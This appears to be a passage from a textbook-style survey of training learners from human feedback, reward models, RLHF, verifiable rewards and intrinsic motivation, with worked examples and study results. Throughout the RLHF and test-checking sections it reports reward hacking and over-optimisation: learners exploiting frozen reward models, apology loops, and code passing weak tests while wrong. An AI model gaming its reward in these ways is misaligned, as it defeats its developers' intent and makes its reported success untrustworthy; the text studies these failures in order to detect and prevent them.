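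### Feedback that depends on how well the learner is doing

Trainers can praise an action from a poor performer and criticise the same action from a good one. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this by asking online participants to teach a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In its first two walks it was either "bad", crossing the forbidden squares, "alright", avoiding them by a detour, or "good", taking the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, the dog took the detour whichever way it had behaved before.

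Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The first step of the third walk was the same for everyone, but its average rating was 9.8 after two bad walks, −18.3 after two alright walks and −10.8 after two good ones. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. The switch from praise to punishment is much better supported, although the experimenters made it more likely by telling participants in advance how well their dog had been trained.

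This isn't carelessness, since the participants who had seen bad walks were praising an improvement. But TAMER tries to predict a single rating for each action in each state, and here no single rating exists. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback is closer to the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is its return minus V(s), the average return the learner would get from state s by following its current policy. Suppose three actions have returns of 0, 5 and 10. While the learner nearly always takes the worst action, V(s) is about 0, so the middle action has an advantage of about +5 and deserves praise. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, V(s) is about 10 and the middle action's advantage falls to about −5. The best action's advantage is then about 0, which would explain why teachers stop praising behaviour that has become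 routine.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, makes recent actions more likely after praise, less likely after punishment, and leaves them unchanged after silence. It does not try to predict ratings. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the feedback equals the advantage, the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. Real trainers cannot calculate advantages and have to estimate the learner's policy by watching it.

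Ordinary praise can mislead TAMER, as it did with the TurtleBot. The trainer first rewarded the robot with many rapid presses for staying still when it saw a ball, and then for moving forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot moved forward.

For example, suppose the rapid presses had raised the predicted reward for staying to 5, and the prediction for moving forward was 3. A single press is worth +1, so TAMER treats 5 as an overestimate. With a step size of 0.6, it lowers the prediction for staying to 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, and moving forward now ranks first. Under COACH, however, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. Engineers using TAMER can check for this error by seeing whether an action's predicted reward drops after praise.

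Using COACH, the TurtleBot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. Using TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed to learn the two that combined several lessons. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who used teaching strategies that COACH was designed to support. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learners that work from raw images in Minecraft.

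These results suggest that reward is better treated as a comment on behaviour than as a quantity to maximise. MacGlashan and colleagues trace this idea partly to a 2015 paper by Mark Ho and others on whether rewards and punishments are "reinforcement or communication". They cite the same paper as evidence that learners which maximise people's feedback often end up in praise loops.

### When trainers stop pressing

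*Cobot* describes a software agent that learned from its users in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Over five months, 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, or about 12 each. Cobot learned the preferences of some of them. But according to MacGlashan and colleagues, its designers reported difficulties because users gave less feedback over time.

*Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) reports that museum visitors' attention changed within a single session of up to 15 minutes. The amount of feedback they gave rose early on and then fell sharply.

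Trainers' feedback does not always fade. Sophie's teachers gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. Some told Thomaz and colleagues that they had given more rewards once they realised their feedback was helping. The researchers also paid the teachers between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could finish alone, which gave them another reason to persist. Feedback probably lasts longer when trainers can see that it works.

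Comparing the rate of presses with a separate measure of performance helps to explain why a trainer has stopped pressing. She may have nothing to add if performance is good, but she has probably lost interest or given up if it is poor.

One possible remedy is to collect feedback that takes no effort. Li and colleagues filmed the museum visitors' faces and trained a model to predict their key presses from their expressions. In a simulation, a learner could improve from the predicted feedback alone. Predictions were more accurate for visitors who had been told to use facial expressions, because they exaggerated them. But the learners in the museum used only the key presses, and a system that read faces would make errors of its own. For example, if a visitor smiled at something her brother said while Mario fell into a pit, the system might mistake the smile for approval of the fall.

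A learner can also draw more feedback by behaving badly. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Knox and others deliberately made the learner's behaviour worse whenever feedback slowed. Trainers responded with more feedback, but performance was lower.

### Showing trainers a score

What trainers see on the screen affects how much they teach, and possibly how well. In the Tetris experiment by Li and colleagues, 51 people could train a TAMER program as often as they liked over seven days. One group saw an ordinary game, another also saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game, and a third saw a chart of the program's uncertainty about each placement.

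| Display | Feedback compared with the ordinary game | Average lines cleared after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | – | 926.5 |
| Lines cleared | 1.7 times more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 3.9 times more | 645.1 |

Trainers who saw the uncertainty chart gave by far the most feedback, but their agents played worst. The chart's bar showed how far the current state was from the three most similar states in which the trainer had given feedback, so any feedback, correct or not, could shrink the bar. Li and colleagues suspect that trainers put shrinking the bar ahead of teaching the agent to play well.

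The evidence that the charts increased feedback is fairly convincing, but the evidence that they affected play is not, because differences that large would arise by chance about one time in four even if the charts had no effect. It would be reasonable to show trainers the score they are supposed to improve, but risky to show them a number they can improve with careless presses.

Even the group with no chart averaged 926.5 lines, compared with about 66 in Knox and Stone's earlier Tetris study. The comparison is rough because the studies differed in training time and in how they measured performance, but it suggests that the earlier study's low result was not a fixed limit on what agents can learn from human reward.

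The museum study, *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015), reports results for 209 adults and 352 children. Visitors trained in groups of up to four, usually families or friends. To test the effect of competition, the researchers showed some of them a leaderboard with everyone's first name, latest score and rank. Visitors with a leaderboard gave more feedback than those without one, though the evidence was borderline among those who used only keys (p = 0.05) and weaker among those told to use facial expressions as well (p = 0.15).

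The effect on game scores is less certain. In the 2015 analysis, learners whose trainers had a leaderboard finished with higher scores, but chance could easily have produced the differences (p = 0.30 and 0.21). A year later, Li and colleagues analysed the experiment with a method that considers several factors at once and found a significant benefit from competition (p = 0.035), which was greatest for the best trainers. Because the result depends on the statistical test, the evidence that a leaderboard produces better feedback is weaker than the evidence that it produces more. Any average benefit was probably small, since the effect on final scores in the 2015 analysis was 0.04 to 0.05, on a scale where researchers usually call 0.1 small.

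## Training a model to stand in for the human judge

A leaderboard may coax a few more presses out of museum visitors, but no trainer can watch a learner that practises for hundreds of hours. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now the standard way to fit language models to people's preferences, extends TAMER's idea of a reward model to much harder tasks. It runs in a loop:

1. The learner acts, and people compare pairs of short samples of its behaviour.
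2. Engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn higher scores from the reward model.
4. People compare samples of the new policy's behaviour, and the loop returns to step 2.

People take part in steps 1 and 4. The reward in step 3 is automatic, so the algorithm can use millions of scores without anyone watching. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), developers have used this loop for the language models Claude and Llama.

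The loop can be applied to any behaviour that people can recognise and so compare, but each reward model is narrower because it has learned only from comparisons on particular tasks.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Researchers had already trained learners from comparisons in fairly simple settings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to large neural networks. Their raters watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than numerical scores.

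The reward model gives a number to every step, and a clip's score is the sum over its steps. The model predicts a rater's choice from the difference between the two scores:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

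Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable. In this example, the adjustment is proportional to 0.27 if the rater chooses A and to 0.73 if she chooses B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more, even when it is a mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the predicted probability of A from 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. Under this assumption, a choice that contradicts a very large difference in scores is probably a mistake, so it barely changes them.

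Comparisons also avoid some problems with reward buttons. A slow trainer no longer rewards the wrong action, because she is judging a recording. Generous praise cannot inflate every score either, because adding the same amount to both clips' scores doesn't change which clip the model predicts she will prefer. But since comparisons don't fix the overall level of the scores, praise loops could still return in tasks that the learner can end early. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks, mainly because they would have revealed information about the goal.

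### Five hours of judgements for fifty million steps

Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward from the learner in eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors who were given a short description of each task made most of the comparisons, taking three to five seconds per comparison.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
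| Enduro, a driving game | 5,500 | Better than the same algorithm with the true score |
| Q*bert, a game of hopping between blocks | 5,500 | Never got past the first level |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Mostly learned, but changes of scenery caused confusion |

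The last three behaviours are the most relevant to a robot that faces unforeseen tasks, because nobody had written a reward for them. The backflip took less than an hour of human time. However, the researchers gave the feedback for those behaviours themselves, and the results with human feedback on the robot tasks and games came from one run each. The method did less well on the games than on the robot tasks. In *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, even a learner trained with a simulated rater that always preferred the higher-scoring clip did worse than one trained on the true score.

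Human ratings sometimes worked better than the official reward. In Enduro, a learner that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so the true score gives it little to learn from. Raters favoured any progress towards passing a car, so the learner could also learn from smaller steps.

Raters judged less than 1% of what the learner did. In the Atari games, each comparison covered two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered 275,000 of 50 million steps, or 0.55%. The judging took about five hours. Judging all of the play would have taken a million comparisons, or more than 1,100 hours at four seconds each.

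The saving is only in people's time. At 15 steps a second, the speed of the clips, 50 million steps take more than 900 hours. A computer can run a game faster, but a physical robot would have to do all the practice in real time.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of what counts in *Pong*, a table tennis game. In some runs the learner avoided losing points but did not try to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The early clips presumably contained too little good play to teach the model the value of scoring.

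### Adding demonstrations and freezing the judge

If a learner never finds good behavior by chance, its raters have nothing useful to compare. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues addressed this by first having the learner imitate a few games played by an expert. The learner then improved through up to 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours. In some runs, the program also created comparisons automatically by pairing the expert's clips with the learner's early ones and marking the expert's as better.

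Across nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They mattered most in games that require long exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where comparisons alone produced no progress. In *Enduro*, however, the expert played rather poorly, and imitation held the learner back.

Most of these runs used simulated raters, which generally gave better results than human ones. The human contractors gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which did little harm in most games. They did more harm when their preferences consistently differed from the game's scoring. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learner sometimes did well by their standard when it dropped the ball and took an easy hit at the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they punished deaths that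 the game does not penalise, and the learner became passive.

Ibarz and colleagues then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new learners from scratch. These learners did not do significantly better in any game than those trained with a reward model that was still changing, and they did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In those three games, the reward model's score rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the new learners found behaviour that the model overrated.

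This is reward hacking, in which the reward rises without the behaviour the designer wanted. It persisted only when the reward model was frozen. While labelling continued, raters saw the new trick as soon as it became common and marked it down. The frozen model had been trained on an earlier learner's behaviour, and a new learner could reach situations that the earlier one had never produced.

### Where true quality peaks

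Researchers call it over-optimisation when further training against a reward model makes the true result worse. Measuring it with people is expensive because each measurement needs many fresh judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written prompts, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

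One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both cases, Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability, and for best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. With d as its square root, these curves fitted the true score:

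best-of-n: true score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly errors offset it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the other curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The following table uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the best-of-n curve.

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
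| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The reward model's score rises with every row of the table. Anyone who looked only at that score would continue past 150 answers and lose what they had gained.

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean then has a true quality 1 point above the mean, on average. The score is too high, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. *Reinforcement Learning from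 Human Feedback* (2026) points out that average accuracy offers little protection, because optimisation concentrates on whatever the model overrates.

Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the result, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training against the reward model, and its performance peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers suspected that this depended on their settings.

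The best-of-n curve has decent support, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then fit data up to n = 60,000. But their gold model is right by definition, so the experiment leaves out cases where human raters mistakenly approve of something that only looks right, such as a robot hand that appears to hold a ball.

### What has changed since

These older results come from Atari games and language models of the GPT-3 generation, but the problem persists. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds over-optimisation across training methods and model sizes. It occurs even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, and finds that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fits those too.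 In a recent example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies, and the language model kept apologising until training collapsed.

Collecting fresh labels reduces over-optimisation, but only up to a point. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the full loop four times with simulated raters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and none eliminated it. Gao and colleagues' equations had suggested similar diminishing returns. If k rounds share a fixed total distance, the benefit grows with log k, so the second round adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. Wolf and colleagues used small language models, so the gains may not level off after the third round in large ones.

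Labelling during training can also save much human work. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter language model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, they matched the best saved version of a system trained on 200,000 collected in advance. The tenfold saving comes from several changes combined, including favouring comparisons that would reduce the reward model's uncertainty. The researchers also forecast, by extrapolation, a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. A model trained on real human feedback simulated the raters throughout.

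Constant updating is risky. Asghari and colleagues note that earlier systems of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Their system avoided this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal.

Someone who cannot collect more labels can still decide how hard to optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

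√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6. That roughly doubles the useful K but increases the gain by only about 40%, if one ignores how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others.

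Experiments over that range clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to M or the square root of M. They are less decisive between log M and the square root of log M, which fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model for the labels and did not train a policy. Their derivation also assumes that the pairs are chosen without using knowledge of which answers are good. Comparing the outputs of an improved policy breaks that assumption, which may be why Asghari and colleagues got so much more from each label.

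*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that corrects the reward model without new labels, using only the original comparisons to keep it accurate on the current policy's answers. This is useful when raters are expensive, but it provides no information about what people think of behaviour they have never seen.

### When to label, check and stop

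The best-supported rule is to keep labelling as the policy changes. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected only 500 of the 5,500 comparisons before training began. They collected the rest during training, at a rate that fell to half its initial value by 5 million steps and a tenth by 45 million. They fitted the reward model to the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new behaviour would influence it. Wolf and colleagues got much better results by pooling the comparisons from every round, so an engineer with enough computing time should probably keep the old ones.

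Some human judgements should be kept out of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, warns that a high reward-model score is not enough and recommends held-out human judgements, safety tests and deliberately difficult prompts. The held-out judgements have to cover what the current policy produces, because a reward model can still predict last month's comparisons accurately while overrating the policy's current outputs.

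A simple check is to have people compare the current policy's outputs with an earlier version's, without knowing which is which. The margin of error on the win rate is about ten percentage points with 100 comparisons and about five with 400. At four seconds each, 400 comparisons of short clips take less than half an hour. Long answers take longer to read, but the same number of comparisons is needed.

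Training should stop when the reward model's score and the human score diverge. *Better Call Reward* (2026) shows how early this can happen with an automatic proxy reward, used there to train a model to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Checking those 84 answers at step 45 and stopping there would have avoided nine tenths of the run. By the end, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

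A project can recover after the reward model's score diverges from the true score. Ibarz and colleagues saw drops in the game score that further labelling reversed. The engineer can return to an earlier version, have people compare samples of the behaviour that the reward model overrated, and refit the reward model. Wolf and colleagues found it safest to restart the policy from the original model in each round, because policies trained further from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

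## Computing the reward with a program or a test

A reward model needs new comparisons as the policy changes. An engineer who can say exactly what counts as success can avoid these comparisons by writing a program that computes the reward from measurements. Dorigo and Colombetti did this for robots in the 1990s with their reinforcement programs. Developers of language models now do it with answer keys and software tests.

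### From a specification to a controller

In *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots towards predefined behaviours. They got the best results when the controller's structure and the training strategy both matched the structure of the behaviour.

Urzelai and colleagues treat the reinforcement program as a specification that learning translates into a working controller. The controller reflects details of the robot and its surroundings that the engineer never modelled and may not know about, such as a sensor that responds weakly on one side. This saves the engineer work but makes the controller hard to understand, so she may need many experiments to find out what it does.

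The Khepera robot was a disc 55 mm across, with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that responded to nearby surfaces. To train it to avoid obstacles, a program compared the sensors' activation before and after each action, and gave a reward of −1 if activation had risen and +1 if it had fallen.

To coordinate the robot's behaviours, the researchers combined this learning with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates. The algorithm tried 100 controllers in each of 40 generations, and each controller took up to 300 actions. The robot performed these actions, at most 1.2 million in total, over about two days without human intervention. A person who took three seconds to judge each action would have needed up to 1,000 hours.

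### Writing a reward for a gripper

The researchers later added a gripper so that Khepera could collect small objects and release them outside its arena. The infrared sensors responded to both objects and walls, and the robot had to learn which it could pick up. The first three steps below follow the researchers' design, and the last two are checks worth making before training.

1. **State the goal.** The robot should pick up loose objects and leave walls alone.
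2. **Choose something measurable.** An optical sensor between the gripper's fingers detects an object there. It does not respond when the robot tries to pick up a wall.
3. **Write the reward.** After each attempt, the program gives +1 if the sensor detects an object and −1 if it does not.
4. **List behaviours that would score without meeting the goal.** The robot might keep picking up the same object, or dirt might cover the sensor. The engineer could deal with the dirt by giving a reward only if the sensor was clear before the attempt.
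5. **Test the program on recorded attempts.** A person watches videos of the attempts and marks each one as a success or a failure. The engineer then runs the program on the sensor readings from the same attempts and looks for disagreements.

Step 4 is also useful for the score that guided the genetic algorithm. The score gave half a point for each object gripped and one point for releasing it outside the arena. If the program counted repeated grips of the same object, a robot that picked up and dropped one object four times would get 2 points, compared with 1.5 for delivering it once. Rewarding only deliveries would prevent this, but the robot would then get no points until it could complete the whole task.

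The recordings in step 5 should include the cases from step 4. There should be many recordings, because a program that falsely rewards about 5% of failures would still correctly reject all of 60 failed attempts about one time in 20.

Automating other parts of training can introduce errors too. To avoid having someone put objects back in the arena, Urzelai and colleagues recorded the infrared readings around a real object and replayed them to the robot as virtual objects. These appeared at random, no matter how many the robot had already collected. Training scores could therefore exceed what was possible with real objects. The best controllers could collect at most five real objects in 300 actions.

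The gripper's reward depended on whether the robot had picked something up, not on the infrared sensors' readings. When the researchers replaced the 10 mm objects with 25 mm ones, the robot sometimes confused the new objects with walls. The optical sensor still gave the right reward, so the robot could adapt without any change to the program.

### Two explanations for bad behaviour

When a trained robot behaves badly, Urzelai and colleagues' rule is to ask whether it failed to learn or learned the wrong thing. The engineer can find out by measuring the robot's reward in new trials and having someone separately judge its behaviour.

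| Reward in new trials | Behaviour, judged separately | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Bad | The robot has not learned the task |
| High | Bad | The program rewards the wrong behaviour |
| Low | Good | The program rejects good behaviour |

More training may help in the first case but will make things worse in the other two. The case of good behaviour with low reward, which is an addition to the original rule, matters because a learner that keeps receiving −1 for good behaviour will eventually abandon it. A program that rejects most good attempts can also prevent learning altogether, so the engineer should check it against known successes before blaming the learner.

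Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failed training runs, gives similar advice for language models. If the reward stays at zero, engineers should check, among other things, the code that extracts the answer. If the reward rises while scores on a separate evaluation fall, they should examine the parts of the reward and audit the model's behaviour.

The separate judgement is necessary even when training appears to go well. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that engineers generally cannot tell from what they observe during training which rewarded answers are wrong. They propose using additional correctness audits to correct the training.

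### Answer keys and software tests

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training language models with automatic checks. The researchers replaced the reward model with a function that gave 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. For about 15,000 maths problems, the function extracted the final answer and compared it with a key. Another 15,000 prompts contained explicit constraints, and each type of constraint needed its own checking function.

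The models improved mostly in the skills that the functions checked. The smaller of the two main models, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on a test of school maths problems, but its average across all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a much larger effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model to put final answers in a set format, such as a box, so that a program could find and check them. For programming problems, the reward came from running the model's code against test cases. The model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without prior training on human examples of reasoning. The researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because such models were prone to reward hacking and took a lot of compute to retrain.

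R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared them with one another:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the checker mistakenly rejects one of the four correct answers, that answer's advantage becomes about −0.5, and the model learns to avoid it. If all 16 answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

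R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. This was a flaw in the reward, which checked the answer and its format but not the language. When DeepSeek's researchers trained the later R1 model, they added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

They also returned to learned reward models for general questions, where there was no answer key for deciding which answer was more helpful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback, because these rewards usually capture only a narrow part of quality.

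### Right answers that fail and wrong ones that pass

Automatic checks also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors and finds that programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct ones. On maths problems, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are correct, but the programs reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Many of these errors come from notation, as when the key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5".

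Software tests can reject correct work too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark containing 500 problems from real software projects. A model has to fix a fault without seeing the tests, and succeeds only if its code passes all of them. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

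In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, and the other 362 may include more faulty ones. The tests served as a benchmark, not as a reward, but a model trained with them would get no reward for many correct solutions. It is rather worrying that the faults remained after three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

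An audit of problems that models fail is also unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such tests in training data for a coding model. The developers had kept only attempts that passed the tests, so the tests effectively served as the reward. Rajan ran 873 of the passing solutions that differed from the reference fix and had a language model review the suspicious ones. It judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, including one in which a login service no longer checked for a secure connection. Two other reviews by language models put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked these judgments.

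OpenAI later found both kinds of error in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Many tests were too strict, and human reviewers found that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass.

### Errors that repeat

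A trainer's occasional slips average out, but a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. The average rewards for right and wrong answers differ by

1 − a − b

where a is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and b is the share of correct answers it rejects. If a checker reverses 40% of rewards at random, the difference is only 0.2. Even so, in one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model whose rewards were reversed for 40% of questions reached 72% on a maths benchmark, compared with 76% without errors. Another model collapsed at 30%, so it would be unwise to rely on this tolerance.

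The formula also doesn't account for which wrong answers the checker accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a 2026 study of systematic checking errors, researchers used a checker that accepted numbers close to the correct answer. They then halved the range of errors it allowed and put it all on one side of the correct answer. The checker initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but training went worse, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate. A model that discovers such a pattern can exploit it, so an average error rate alone doesn't show that a checker is safe.

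Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a small language model on the same 250 programming exercises. One copy's code had to pass about three tests per exercise, and the other's about a hundred. Across five repetitions, the weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but performance on new exercises differed by only 0.20 points. An audit found that nearly half of the apparently false rewards had gone to code that was definitely wrong.

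The rate of false rewards did not grow, and untrained models already made the same mistakes, so the models had probably not learned to exploit the tests. But Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so the result is weak evidence about larger models or longer runs.

Zhang also tried a check that needs little compute and can be done before training. The untrained model writes 16 solutions to each exercise, and the engineer counts how many pass the weak tests but fail the strong ones. This count predicted well which exercises would later produce false rewards (rank correlation 0.80). New tests need checking too, because Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to repair weak ones failed on the reference solution. A replacement test should therefore accept a known good solution and reject the wrong one that prompted it.

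### The cost of each new task

A program saves trainers' time, but people have to specify each new task. The same maths checker can grade thousands of problems, as long as each has a correct answer in the key. Software problems need their own tests, which people have to maintain. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, which is about 33 minutes per task across the whole set.

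This work grows as developers move beyond maths and code. People who build training tasks told Epoch AI, a research organisation, that demand was growing for tasks based on office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. They found it hard to coordinate more task builders while maintaining quality. For work with no clearly correct answer, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift towards language models that grade against written criteria, but someone still has to choose the criteria.

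Khepera's gripper program adapted to larger objects because the goal stayed the same. If an owner wanted the objects sorted by colour, the optical sensor could not detect whether a red one had gone into the right box. An engineer would have to find a measurement that showed this, then write and test another program.

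## Building in rewards for sensations, novelty and learning progress

An engineer could write another program to reward sorting by colour. But Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that a robot that learns throughout its life should eventually manage thousands of tasks, and they consider it impractical to design a reward for each. Developmental roboticists therefore look for rewards that aren't tied to a particular task. They use built-in responses to pain and sweetness, as well as intrinsic rewards, which the robot computes from its own experience, for example from how new something is or how much it is learning.

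### Pain, sweetness and surprise

In Huang and Weng's value system, the programmer decides how the built-in values of pain and sweetness change over time. Their example is a newborn that feels a continuous pain less strongly than it did at first. A robot whose pain value faded in this way would have less and less reason to move away from whatever was damaging it.

Most of a robot's actions cause neither pain nor sweetness, so Huang and Weng added novelty, which the robot can compute at every step.

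For each action in each situation, the robot stores a prediction of what it will sense next. Novelty is the gap between this prediction and what it actually senses:

novelty = √(average of (predicted − actual)² / σ²)

The average covers all the sensor values, and σ is the usual size of the gap for each one, so a gap counts for more when the sensor is normally predictable. Suppose a robot with two sensor values predicts 0.5 for the first, which turns out to be 0.8, and predicts the second correctly. If the first prediction is usually wrong by about 0.3, novelty is √((1 + 0)/2), or about 0.7. If it is usually wrong by only 0.1, the same gap gives √((9 + 0)/2), or about 2.1.

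The robot adds this novelty to any reward or punishment from the trainer. Punishment gets the largest weight because research on animals suggests that it changes behaviour fastest. With illustrative weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is

total reward = 0.5 × punishment + 0.3 × positive reward + 0.2 × novelty

As before, a "bad" press counts as −1 and a "good" press as +1.

| Trainer's press | Novelty | Total reward |
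|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 0.9 | −0.5 + 0.18 = −0.32 |
| None | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| "Good" | 0 | 0.30 |
| "Good" | 0.9 | 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48 |

In these cases the trainer's press outweighs novelty, but the weights alone don't guarantee this because the formula sets no upper limit on novelty. A novelty value of 2.5 would cancel a "bad" press. An engineer who wants every press to outweigh novelty can cap novelty at 1.

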